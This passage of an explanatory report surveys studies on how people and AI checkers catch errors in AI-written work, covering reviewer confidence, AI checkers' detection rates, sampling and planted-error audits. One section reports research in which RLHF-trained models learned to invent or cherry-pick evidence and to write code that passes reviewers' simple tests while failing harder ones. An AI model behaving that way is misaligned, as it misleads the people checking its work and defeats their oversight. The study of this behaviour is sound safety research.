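The green check marks may have contributed to this. The researchers wrote the checklist by hand but relied on the agent's account of its own work, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the display showed a check mark. Participants also tended to check things that were easy to verify, such as arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere. Confirming easy details may make reviewers more confident in details they haven't checked.

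### Programmers who checked the wrong things

Researchers can trace missed errors in more detail in programming studies, because software can record each test a person runs. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, contained an obvious error that made the built-in checks fail in two others, and contained a silent error in the remaining two. The silent errors broke one of the task's requirements but still passed the checks. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

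Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent errors with usable results, or 39%. The rate varied widely by error. In a billing task, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, and nine of twelve people fixed it. In a scheduling task, the code wrongly merged classes that ran back to back, and only one of twelve fixed it. Average confidence was high in both tasks, at 4.5 out of 5 for billing and 4.1 for scheduling.

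Few of the misses came from people who did nothing. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did at least one check beyond the required one. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far they got with each of the 43 errors they failed to fix:

| How far the participant got | Errors left unfixed |
|---|---|
| Ran only the built-in checks | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
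| Tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the error but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the error but did not manage to fix it | 4 |

In about two thirds of the failures, the participant had not tested any specific risk. In the billing task, someone could rerun the example or ask the agent to check its code without learning anything about refunds. To expose the error, they had to enter a charge and an equal refund and see whether the balance came to zero. Testing cancelled charges would have been sensible but would not have exposed it.

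Report reviewers can make the mistake of relying on general checks, such as opening every link, rereading the summary and asking the agent whether it is sure. These checks take time and feel like review, but they are unlikely to reveal, for example, that a growth rate is wrong. An organisation that records only whether someone reviewed a report, or how many links they opened, therefore learns little about how many errors remain.

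In this study too, participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether their solutions were right. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases (79%) where they failed to fix a silent error. On average, they were almost as confident in wrong solutions as in right ones.

Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. The ratings averaged 4.1 out of 5 when participants fixed the error and 3.5 when they didn't. Most participants who fixed one silent error and missed the other rated themselves as more thorough on the one they fixed. The ratings were less useful for comparing people, because some participants simply gave higher scores than others. A team could therefore ask reviewers which sections they checked less carefully than usual, instead of how confident they are in the report.

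Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. This doesn't mean five more minutes would have been enough to catch the missed errors, because the longer time includes correcting the code, and people who already suspected a problem had reason to continue. Participants who fixed the error also spent 62% of their time without typing, compared with 43% for those who didn't. They may have been reading or thinking, which is easy to mistake for inattention in activity logs.

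Beginners fixed 17% of the silent errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. This suggests that knowing the subject may matter more in report review than experience working with AI.

### What a visible failure does to later checking

Dissanayake and colleagues tested whether people who have seen an agent fail keep checking its answers more carefully. In interviews before the main experiment, one person said that an AI's citation of a nonexistent article had "snapped me out of it".

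Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came between the two. The difference remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. But the 11 cases came from six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive, not conclusive. Overall, participants were about equally likely to catch a silent error whether it came before or after a visible failure.

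If the effect is real, a dead link in a report might make a reviewer check the next few claims closely and then relax after finding them correct. In a report where 99% of the claims are right, many correct claims would usually come between a visible failure and the next silent error.

Learning about their own misses may have had a more lasting effect on participants. After three tasks, the researchers showed them how their solutions had done, which is feedback that reviewers at work rarely get. The share of silent errors participants fixed then rose from 28% in the first half to 51% in the second. They were no more likely to make extra checks, but they chose more relevant ones and understood the results better. Practice and suspicion may each explain part of the improvement. One participant said that failing a task had made them think "there might be a trap in the questions".

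### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

An AI's training can also make its errors harder to catch. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method. Developers collect people's judgments of a model's answers, train a second model to predict those judgments, and train the first model to score well on the predictions. If people sometimes approve wrong answers, the first model can improve its score by producing more wrong answers of that kind.

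The researchers tested two small models, one that answered questions about long passages and one that wrote programs. For the questions, 35 people saw the model's choice and its argument, and had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right. The passages ran to several thousand words, too long to read in full in that time. For the programs, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether the code was correct, and could run their own tests. Correct judgments earned them more money.

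Training barely improved the models' correctness, but it made people approve their answers more often. The share of the question-answering model's wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65% in one version of the experiment and from 47% to 70% in another. Each question had only two possible answers, so someone flipping a coin would have accepted about 50%. The share of wrong programs that people accepted rose by 18 percentage points.

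The question-answering model had learned to pick out favourable evidence or invent it, and to defend wrong answers with consistent arguments. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot study mostly wrote simple tests. It learned to write programs that passed the reviewers' tests but failed harder ones. Its programs also became harder to read and contained fewer of the common mistakes that people look for.

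These models were much weaker than current research agents, and the reviewers had very little time, so the size of the effect may not carry over. The mechanism could still matter wherever training rewards an answer for looking right. If a developer trains an agent on ratings from people who reward plausible citations but rarely open them, the agent could learn to produce plausible citations. The agent would gain less from convincing errors if raters fully checked the sources.

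### Errors were common in every study

All of these studies gave reviewers plenty of errors to find. They also counted different things as a catch, so their rates can't be ranked or averaged:

| Study | How common errors were | What counted as a catch | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schroter and colleagues | Nine major errors in every paper | The reviewer reported the error | 29–33% |
| Huang and colleagues | About 41% of claims | The student judged the claim unsupported | 53–73% of planted errors |
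| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, final study | 50% of answers | The participant judged the answer wrong | 54% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Silent errors in a third of tasks, visible ones in another third | The participant fixed the code | 39% |

The 41% for Huang and colleagues includes both the 120 planted errors and the 27% of other claims found to be unsupported. None of the studies measured detection when 1% of claims are wrong. If the low-prevalence effect applies to written reports, reviewers would miss a larger share of the same errors at that rate.

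A rough calculation shows how large the drop could be. With the original display, the web-agent participants caught 54% of wrong answers and raised false alarms on 8% of correct ones, which corresponds to a sensitivity of about 1.5 and a criterion of about 0.6 in the signal detection model. In Fleck and Mitroff's search for tools, people without a correction key started with about the same criterion, and it rose by 0.8 when targets became rare. If the web-agent participants' criterion rose by the same amount and their sensitivity didn't change, their detection rate would fall from 54% to about 24%, and their false alarm rate from 8% to about 1.5%.

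Nobody has shown that people who check written claims shift their standard by that amount. The drop could also be larger, because the calculation covers only that shift, not any reduction in effort.

A direct measurement would take a lot of reviewer time. If 1% of claims were wrong, one group of reviewers would have to check 5,000 claims to encounter 50 wrong ones. At 25 minutes per claim, the average in the project by Huang and colleagues, that would take about 2,100 hours, roughly five times as long as their whole project.

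## Using AI checkers to help human reviewers

An AI checker is an AI system that looks for errors in a finished report and gives its evidence. It could spare human reviewers much of the searching. The reviewer gets a short list of objections instead of reading 200 claims to find perhaps two errors. For example, the checker might object that the report gives a growth rate of 8% where the filing has 0.8%, and link to the line in the filing. The reviewer then decides which objections are right.

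### How a checker changes the odds

Suppose a share $p$ of the claims is wrong, and the checker flags a share $r$ of the wrong claims and a share $f$ of the correct ones. The share of flagged claims that are really wrong is then

$$\frac{p\,r}{p\,r+(1-p)\,f}.$$

If 1% of claims are wrong and the checker flags 80% of them along with 8% of the correct ones, about 9% of the flagged claims are wrong. If it flags only 1% of the correct claims, about 45% of the flagged claims are wrong. Errors are therefore much more common among the flagged claims than in the full report, which should weaken the low-prevalence effect. In the signal detection model, an ideal reviewer with a $d'$ of 2 who considers a miss as bad as a false alarm misses 90% of errors at 1% prevalence, 56% at 9% and 19% at 45%. The attached evidence should also raise $d'$, because comparing two lines of text is easier than finding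 the right line in a long filing.

A reviewer who reads only the checker's objections will miss every error the checker doesn't flag. If the checker flags a share $r$ of the errors and the reviewer accepts a share $h$ of the correct objections, the overall detection rate is $r\,h$, which can never exceed $r$. When both are 80%, the detection rate is 64%, little better than the unaided reviewer's 60% in the 200-claim example. About half of such reports would still contain an error.

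Reviewing the unflagged claims as well is difficult. In this example, only about 0.2% of them are wrong, so errors are five times rarer than before. The reviewer may also assume that these claims are correct because the checker did not flag them.

### The audit procedure in DeepFact

Huang and colleagues, whose specialists judged only 60.8% of the hidden test claims correctly on their own, then had the same specialists work with AI checkers. They call the procedure audit-then-score. Its purpose was to build a reliable answer key for testing checkers, but it also shows how people judge a checker's objections. It works like this:

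1. A specialist judges every claim alone and gives a short reason. These verdicts form the first answer key.
2. An AI checker searches the literature and judges the same claims. Where it disagrees with the key, it submits its own verdict and evidence.
3. The specialist compares the two sides and accepts the checker's verdict only if its evidence or reasoning is stronger.
4. The researchers update the key with the accepted changes and score the checker against the new version.
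5. The cycle repeats with another checker.

The researchers told the specialists that both their own verdicts and the checkers' contained mistakes, but didn't tell them how good each checker was. The first checker was SmolAgents, a general-purpose research agent. The other two were versions of DeepFact-Eval, which the team built for this job. DeepFact-Eval searches for relevant documents, summarises them, and goes back to each one with questions about details the summary left out.

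| Round | Checker | Claims needing expert work | Share of expert time | Hidden test claims judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | None | 621 | 65.5% | 60.8% (87 of 143) |
| First audit | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 361 | 21.1% | 80.4% (115) |
| Second audit | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 247 | 7.7% | 85.3% (122) |
| Third audit | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 182 | 5.7% | 90.9% (130) |

The three audits took 34.5% of the specialists' time, and the first one produced about two thirds of the improvement. In the first audit, settling a dispute over a claim took a little over half as long as judging a claim from scratch. It took about 30% as long in the later audits, when the specialists already knew the reports well.

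As the specialists' accuracy rose, the share of planted errors they caught must have risen too, from at most 73% in the initial round to at least 89% after the third audit. To get 130 answers right after that audit, they must have caught at least 107 of the 120 planted errors. The published scores don't show whether false alarms also rose.

Huang and colleagues also report how verdicts changed, in percentages that match the first audit and correspond to these counts:

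| Specialist's first verdict | Checker's verdict | Specialist right after audit | Specialist wrong after audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 64 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 19 | 4 |
| Wrong | Right | 32 | 8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 16 |

When the checker was right and the specialist was wrong, the specialist switched to the right answer in 32 of 40 cases. Specialists who were right when the checker was wrong switched to the wrong answer in only 4 of 23 cases. Specialists using the checker gave 115 right answers, more than they gave without it and more than the 104 they would have given by accepting all its verdicts.

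The method's weakness is that the audit corrected none of the 16 claims that the specialist and the checker had both got wrong (last row). These made up more than half of the 28 claims that were still wrong after the audit.

### Could a second look explain the improvement?

The specialists saw the same claims again in each round, and no comparison group rechecked them unaided for the same extra time. Some of the improvement may therefore come from checking the claims again. The audits added about 53% to the time spent in the initial round, and specialists would probably have found some mistakes if they had spent that time rereading the sources on their own.

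The specialists didn't improve because someone had told them the answers, since the researchers revealed the hidden claims only after the last audit.

Specialists had little reason to reconsider the 16 shared mistakes, because the procedure sends a claim back to them only when the checker disagrees. Those mistakes are therefore weak evidence that a second look achieves nothing without a correct objection. In disputes, specialists changed their verdict 80% of the time when they had been wrong and 17% of the time when they had been right, so they weren't simply giving way to the checker. Its evidence may have persuaded them, or they may have looked again and seen the mistake for themselves.

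A better experiment would have three groups of reviewers. One would see the checker's objections with their evidence, another would learn only which claims to recheck, and the third would recheck claims of their own choosing for the same length of time. The second group matters because a checker could help just by pointing reviewers to the right sentence.

The checkers are also hard to compare because the strongest one came last, when the specialists had already seen the claims several times. The improvement in the third audit was statistically significant, but the analysis treated the 15 reports as independent even though apparently only five specialists had judged them.

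Nobody tested what happens without the initial unaided round, which took two thirds of the time. An organisation could save time by skipping it and showing reviewers the objections straight away, but those reviewers would have no verdict of their own to defend against a wrong objection. Settling fewer disputes may be a safer way to save time. When Huang and colleagues replayed their records with only a random half of the disputes settled in each round, final accuracy was still 85.3%.

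### How many errors AI checkers find

The GPT-5 version of DeepFact-Eval was the best checker that Huang and colleagues tested. Judging by its published scores, it caught roughly 80% of the unsupported claims and wrongly flagged about 8% of the supported ones. These figures may overstate its accuracy, because the final answer key includes objections that the specialists had accepted from the same checker. Four older checkers, which compare claims with short search snippets, wrongly flagged between 42% and 63% of the supported claims. At those rates, each would raise at least 80 false objections to a report with 198 correct claims.

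Most other tests use scientific papers. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built a checker in which one GPT-5 model looks for objective mistakes and a second tries to remove false alarms. Human experts examined 316 of its objections and confirmed 263, a precision of 83%. The researchers also planted 90 errors in copies of five of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of the errors.

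The precision figure probably doesn't carry over to reports with few errors. The experts were the paper's authors, and they examined only papers in which the checker had flagged a potentially serious mistake. Precision also depends on how many mistakes the papers contain, and the checker flagged an average of 4.7 per paper across 2,500 papers. If real mistakes were ten times rarer and the checker raised just as many false objections, about 26 objections would be right and 53 wrong, and precision would fall to 33%.

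For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 subtle errors in ten psychology papers, some of them by deleting important text, after AI models found nearly all the errors in an easier first set. The best single system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, so the improvement came from using different systems.

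The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. A careful reviewer might ask whether the researchers had left anything out. A checker could miss an omission in a research report in the same way, since there is no false sentence to test.

Litvak did not measure false alarms, and an AI judge decided which errors each system had caught, with only some spot checks by a person. Pooling the systems' comments would also create a lot of work, because together they made about 3,640, or 364 per paper, including duplicates. Many may have been valid, because the original papers had faults of their own, but a human would still have to sort through them.

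A larger audit, *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, did measure false alarms. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning papers and ran twelve AI reviewers on them. Skepthical, built by the same team, did best in astrophysics, finding 71% of the errors. The best result in machine learning was 81%, from GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions.

The best systems caught 91% of numerical errors in both fields, but only 47% of citation errors in astrophysics and 60% in machine learning. These citation errors included misquoted figures and reversed conclusions, similar to the silent errors in research reports. In astrophysics, Skepthical did much better on them than any other system because it is designed to always fetch and read the cited papers. Claude Code, a general-purpose agent, could have fetched them too but never did. In machine learning,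 requiring a system to read the cited papers gave no clear advantage, apparently because the models could already draw on more of the literature without fetching it.

Claude Code also found more of the astrophysics errors with detailed instructions (61%) than with a one-sentence request to referee the paper (29%). With the detailed instructions, it began to write small programs to check the numbers. Someone who pastes a report into a chatbot and asks whether it contains mistakes may therefore get a much weaker check than the same model could provide.

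False alarms were rare by the audit's count. On the original papers, fewer than 10% of most systems' objections were clearly false, and 7 of Skepthical's 205 were. But objections to mathematics were false far more often, 30% of the time in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. The count leaves out ambiguous objections, and the AI judges that assessed general objections often disagreed with one another.

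Faulty reasoning is probably harder for checkers to catch than wrong numbers. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2026) planted flaws in the logic connecting papers' results to their conclusions and found no significant effect on the reviews that AI systems wrote. Their study first appeared in 2025, so it doesn't cover the newest models, but the audit by Zubeldia and colleagues also suggests that checkers struggle more with reasoning. The more capable systems caught an average of 41–45% of errors such as a method that contradicted the results or a mention of evidence that appeared nowhere in the paper, but they caught 54–71% of typos and similar slips.

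### A trial in which AI assistance did not help

Good AI checkers don't guarantee better human reviews. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Each team had seven hours to reproduce selected results from a published social science paper, find errors in its code and data, and propose further tests of its conclusions. Human-only teams worked without AI, AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT as they liked, and AI-led teams had to do everything through ChatGPT and could not read the paper or its code themselves.

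| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams (people) | 33 (92) | 35 (93) | 35 (103) |
| Teams that reproduced the results | 31 | 32 | 13 |
| Average minutes to reproduce them | 82 | 93 | 180 |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

AI assistance gave no measurable advantage on any of the main outcomes. Human-only teams found a total of 56 major errors, compared with 26 for AI-assisted teams. After adjustment for differences between teams and events, AI-assisted teams found about one fewer major error per team (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 1.7). The differences in minor errors and speed could easily be due to chance. In later discussion groups, AI-assisted participants nevertheless said ChatGPT had sped up their work.

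The evidence that AI made error detection worse is not conclusive. Human-only teams varied widely in how many major errors they found, and those using the statistics program Stata found significantly more than everyone else. Brodeur and colleagues also measured the share of errors already known to the organisers that each team missed. This averaged about 85%, with no significant difference between human-only and AI-assisted teams.

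Improvements in AI can't fully explain the contrast with DeepFact. The trial ran from February to November 2024 with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are far weaker than the models in the 2026 audits. But the largest improvement in DeepFact came with GPT-4.1, released only months after the trial ended.

The task was also different. The teams had to decide what to ask ChatGPT, follow up on its answers and still search the code themselves, without a list of specific objections to work from. A DeepFact specialist had a single claim, two competing verdicts and the reasons for each. Evidence from a source can settle such a dispute in minutes, but when a chatbot says that some code looks fine, the reviewer still has nearly all the checking to do.

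The teams also had ChatGPT from the start, while the DeepFact specialists formed their own view first. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that people with AI may have felt less responsible for the result, and they paid nobody for finding errors. The trial compared randomly assigned groups given the same amount of time, whereas DeepFact compared people with their own earlier performance, so its result includes any benefit from the second look. A randomised trial of a modern checker on research reports would show how much of the DeepFact improvement remains.

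### When people follow the AI's answer

An AI checker is most dangerous when it is wrong and the reviewer believes it. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) studied how people use AI answers to questions that are difficult for the AI. The questions covered facts, long texts, specialist knowledge and possible deception. Participants saw the two answers that GPT-5-mini ranked as most likely, each with a short explanation, before giving their own.

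People working alone correctly answered 28.4% of the 122 test questions the AI was least confident about. When they saw the AI's answers, they got 38.3% right, about the same as the AI's own 37.7%. Seeing the answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the AI's first choice was correct, and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. People tended to settle on the AI's first answer and discount the second, even when the second was correct.

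The participants were members of the public, and they saw suggested answers instead of objections with sources. This may be why they resisted wrong answers less well than the DeepFact specialists did. But the study shows that a reviewer's apparent improvement can come almost entirely from copying the checker's answers. Such a reviewer adds little protection against the checker's mistakes, and the problem won't show up in average accuracy if the checker is usually right.

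Xu and colleagues also tried splitting each question into smaller ones and giving people those the AI was unsure about. This method did not show the same gap between right and wrong AI answers, but it failed to help people detect deception. When a conversation was about gardening, for example, the AI produced questions about gardening but none about whether someone was being deceptive. A checker that splits a report's conclusion into separate facts could similarly confirm each fact without checking whether the conclusion follows from them.

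Relying too much on a checker can do harm in two ways. A reviewer who accepts a false objection will replace a correct claim with a wrong one, as in the four cases where the checker misled a DeepFact specialist. A reviewer who assumes that unflagged claims are correct will pass every error the checker missed. An organisation could go a long time without noticing the second mistake because, unlike the first, it leaves no record of an edit. Having reviewers write down their own verdicts on the most important claims before they see the checker's would guard against both mistakes, though it would take up some of the time saved.

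### Errors that the writer and the checker both miss

If the same model writes and checks a report, it may make the same mistake both times. For example, an agent that confuses operating cash flow with free cash flow when writing a memo may miss the error when checking it. Planted errors are a poor test of this problem because whoever planted them knew they were wrong, while an agent's own mistakes often come from a misunderstanding that another copy of the model could share. None of these studies measured how often a checker misses errors made by its own model.

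Several studies measured how much different AI checkers overlap in the errors they miss. In Litvak's test of eleven systems, 7% of the errors were missed by all eleven. If the systems had missed errors independently, that figure would have been about 0.015%, so some errors were evidently hard for all of them.

Zubeldia and colleagues calculated the correlation between the errors that different reviewers caught, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means that they caught exactly the same ones. For pairs of systems in astrophysics, it ranged from about 0.2 to 0.54. If two checkers each miss a share $m$ of the errors and the correlation is $\rho$, the share that both miss is

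$$m^2+\rho\,m(1-m).$$

Two checkers that each miss 30% of errors would together miss 9% if their misses were independent. With a correlation of 0.27, as between Skepthical and Claude Code with detailed instructions, they would miss about 15%. With a correlation of 0.54, they would miss about 20%. A second checker is still worth having, but it helps less the more it resembles the first. On citations and numbers, the correlation between Skepthical and Claude Code was only about 0.04, perhaps because one relied on reading the cited papers and the other on writing programs.

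For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists rated 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. Pairs of AI reviewers overlapped in 21% of their criticisms, compared with 3% for pairs of human reviewers. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms raised points that no human reviewer had made. But the AI reviewers also shared weaknesses that the humans did not, such as losing track of material across long papers and having limited knowledge of a specialty's usual methods. Agreement among AI reviewers can therefore result from a shared weakness.

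A human and a checker may each catch errors that the other misses. In the first DeepFact audit, which covered 143 claims, the specialists initially got 56 wrong and the checker got 39 wrong. If their mistakes had been independent, both would have been wrong on about 15 claims, and they were both wrong on 16. The sample is small and consists mostly of planted errors, but it gives no sign that the specialists and the checker tended to make the same mistakes. Independence also matters when the overlap between two reviewers' findings is used to estimate how many errors remain.

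A human reviewer's independence is useful only if the reviewer looks at something the checker did not flag. Zubeldia and colleagues found that Skepthical missed citation and numerical errors mainly because it never selected the relevant claims for checking. A list of objections doesn't show which claims were skipped, because it leaves out both unchecked claims and claims that passed. A checker should therefore also list the claims it checked and the sources it opened, so that the reviewer can start with the important claims it skipped.

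## Sampling, planted errors and second reviewers

A reviewer with an hour for a 200-claim report has to leave most claims unchecked, even with a good AI checker. Someone must decide which claims to check and estimate how many errors remain in the rest. Random samples and planted errors mostly help with the estimate, while risk-based review mostly helps remove errors. A second reviewer can help with both.

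### What a random sample can measure

To take a random sample, the reviewer needs only a list of the claims. The reviewer draws some of them by lot, checks each one thoroughly and counts the errors. This is a poor way to clean up a single report. Suppose two of the 200 claims are wrong and the reviewer checks 40 claims perfectly. The chance that the sample contains neither error is

$$\frac{160}{200}\times\frac{159}{199}\approx 0.64,$$

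and the chance that it contains both is only 4%. For a 95% chance of including both, the reviewer would have to check 195 of the 200 claims.

Sampling works much better for estimating an agent's error rate across many reports. If a share $q$ of the agent's claims is wrong, the chance that $n$ independent random claims are all correct is $(1-q)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $n$ gives

$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-q)}\approx\frac{3}{q}.$$

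If a reviewer finds no errors in $n$ random claims, the error rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence, which statisticians call the rule of three. A reviewer must therefore check about 300 claims and find no errors to show that fewer than 1% are wrong. One error among the 300 raises the upper limit to about 1.6%, and two raise it to about 2.1%.

Lijo applies the rule to the decision to stop checking an AI's drafts. In one example, an error takes 5 minutes to find and 10 minutes to repair, and a missed error wastes 10 hours. Checking is no longer worthwhile once fewer than 0.85% of drafts are wrong. To establish that the rate is that low, someone has to check 352 drafts and find no errors.

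A limit on the error rate per claim is much weaker than the same limit per report. At an error rate of 1% per claim, up to 87% of 200-claim reports contain an error. To show that fewer than 1% of such reports contain one, a team would need to check 300 reports in a row, or 60,000 claims, without finding an error. Even for the claim limit, where the test is 300 correct claims in a row, a good agent can fail by bad luck. An agent with a true error rate of 0.5% has a 22% chance of passing, and one with a rate of 0.1% would fail about a quarter of the time.

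The formula assumes independent errors, but the Codex agent's mistakes in the investment memos were clustered. A team should therefore sample a few claims from each of many reports rather than every claim from a few reports. It should also start a new sample when the agent changes or gets a different kind of task.

The people who check the sample make mistakes too. If they catch only 60% of errors, finding none in 300 claims shows only that the true error rate is below about 1.7%. False alarms distort the estimate more when errors are rare. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives an example in which 0.1% of items break a rule and an AI labeller wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. About half of the flagged items are then false alarms, and the measured rate is 90% too high.

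For a reviewer with detection rate $d$ and false alarm rate $f$, a standard correction turns the measured rate $m$ into an estimate of the true one:

$$\hat p=\frac{m-f}{d-f}.$$

If 1% of claims are wrong, a reviewer with a 60% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate will flag about 5.6% of them. Correcting for both rates recovers the 1%, but only if the team knows the false alarm rate very accurately. If the team believed the false alarm rate was 4%, it would estimate that 2.8% of claims were wrong. Having someone else recheck every flagged claim is safer because the team doesn't need to correct for false alarms.

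The team also has to define an error before it starts. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes a study in which clinicians found errors in 6.2% of AI-written clinical notes and an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the same notes. In another study, changing the criteria given to one AI judge lowered the measured error rate on 100 notes from 35.2% to 9.1%. Differences this large could hide an improvement in the agent.

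### Sending reviewers the riskiest claims

In risk-based review, the reviewer scores each claim, then starts with the highest-scoring claims and works down the list until time runs out. A sensible score is the chance that the claim is wrong multiplied by the damage the error would do. A claim with a 2% chance of causing a $10,000 mistake has an expected cost of $200, ten times that of a claim with a 20% chance of causing a $100 mistake. If the claims take different times to check, the reviewer should divide each expected cost by the minutes required.

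The US food-aid programme SNAP shows how targeted review differs from a random audit. Each month, state auditors draw random cases, re-examine the files and interview the households again. The federal government uses the results to estimate each state's payment error rate. These audits measure mistakes after the state has set the benefit. To prevent mistakes, states can also have experienced staff check selected cases before payment.

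Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated several ways of choosing those cases from the audit records. A statistical risk score picks out cases likely to contain an error but doesn't show where it is. An AI flag points to a specific discrepancy, such as a wage that differs from the payslip. In the simulations, the typical state spent about seven times as much to get below the 6% error rate at which penalties begin when it used risk scores alone as when it used scores and flags together.

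The size of that gap depends partly on the assumptions. Chohlas-Wood assumed that checking a flag takes 5 minutes and fixes a real error 80% of the time, while searching one part of a case without a flag takes 10 minutes and succeeds half the time. The combined method stayed cheaper in most states when these assumptions changed, but this was a simulation in which no AI read any case files. It also assumed that AI can't flag income that an applicant never reported. AI flags alone got 19 of 27 jurisdictions below the limit, while the combined method got 26 below it because staff also searched unflagged cases. Reviewers likewise need to search the unflagged parts of a research report to find omissions.

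Metzger (2026), in *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?*, tested risk scores on real AI output. Three AI models translated 15,493 passages of Buddhist scripture from Pali, an ancient Indian language. About 2.9% of the translations contained a major error. Metzger's initial score combined how rare the original wording was, how much the translation differed from the other two, and how far its meaning was from the source. The 40% of translations it ranked riskiest contained 63% of the major errors, compared with 40% for a random selection of the same size.

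Capturing an error here means sending it to a reviewer, who may still miss it. A reviewer with a 60% detection rate would catch only about 38% of all the major errors this way. A formula in *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives the error rate among the items that nobody reviews. If $p$ is the overall error rate, $b$ the share of items reviewed and $R$ the share of errors captured, the rate is

$$p\,\frac{1-R}{1-b}=0.029\times\frac{0.368}{0.6}\approx 0.018.$$

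The unreviewed translations would therefore still have a major error rate of 1.8%, not far below the original 2.9%.

Improving the score helped more than reviewing more translations. When the score relied mainly on rare wording, the riskiest 20% contained about 61% of major errors. That share averaged 55% when Metzger tested the method on passages not used to choose its weights. Having three strong AI models grade each translation against the original worked best. In a test set of 3,000, the worst-graded 10% contained 82% of the major errors.

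AI also supplied most of the labels treated as correct in this study, including those behind the 63%. Three AI judges voted on each test translation, using a published human translation as a guide, and Metzger, who has formal training in Pali, labelled 500. The judges were the same three models that graded best, so some of their success may only reflect the models' agreement with their own labels. A translation with a major error received a worse grade than another translation 97% of the time by the judges' labels and 92% by Metzger's, although Metzger's 500 were chosen to include many difficult cases.

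An agent's own confidence can also serve as a risk score. *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) tested AI tools on six kinds of document work common in regulated financial firms, such as extracting fund terms and reconciling balances. When a tool gave no confidence ratings, a reviewer had no basis for skipping anything. When tools had to cite a passage and state their confidence for each answer, the share needing review fell to 49%. Ahuja set the confidence cut-off on half of the cases and tested it on the rest, where errors stayed within a 1% limit in 17 of 20 configurations. Asking the tools to recheck their own work reduced the share to 44%, but the limit then held in only 16 of 20.

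For four of the six tasks, a script chose the correct values first and then wrote documents around them, so the answers didn't depend on anyone's reading. The other two tasks used real filings, and the scoring tested only whether each quoted passage appeared in the filing. Even so, one answer key was wrong. Two models lost marks for correct answers, and a third looked perfect because its answers matched the key's error. Ahuja noticed the error only because the result seemed implausible.

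The 49% figure is probably too optimistic for research reports. Ahuja calculated it without human reviewers, so it doesn't account for errors that people miss in the answers they inspect. The scripted documents were also cleaner than real ones. On the task most like report writing, summarising a long filing with citations, the tools' confidence was higher for a correct answer than for a wrong one only 52% of the time, barely better than the 50% that guessing would give.

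For reports, the agent's log may offer better clues. A team could give high risk scores to claims that cite pages the agent never opened, figures the agent calculated itself, and sentences that merge several sources. It should also check a random sample of the low-scoring claims, because any scoring method can give low scores to a whole kind of error. In Metzger's study, the lowest-risk fifth of translations still had a major error rate of 1.8%. Checking only high-scoring claims would also give a misleading estimate of the overall error rate. Metzger's test set, which deliberately overrepresented risky translations, had a rate of 6.9%, more than twice the rate in the full collection.

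### How airports plant threats

Airports have long used planted errors to measure how well people find rare targets. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues describe the airports' system, threat image projection, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. It inserts a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-rays of between 1% and 4% of passengers' bags. An officer who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether it was planted. If it was, the officer examines the bag again without the image. If not, colleagues search the bag.

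The same procedure could work for research reports:

1. Keep the original report and make a copy for the reviewer.
2. Alter a few correct claims in the copy, and record the original and altered wording of each.
3. Tell the reviewer that the report contains planted errors, but not how many or where.
4. After each verdict on an altered claim, tell the reviewer whether they caught the error.
5. Show the reviewer the original claim and have them check that too.
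6. Transfer the reviewer's genuine corrections to the original report, and discard the copy.

The fifth step is easy to forget, but it matters because a reviewer who spots a planted error has checked the altered claim, not the original that readers will see. The original might be wrong in some other way.

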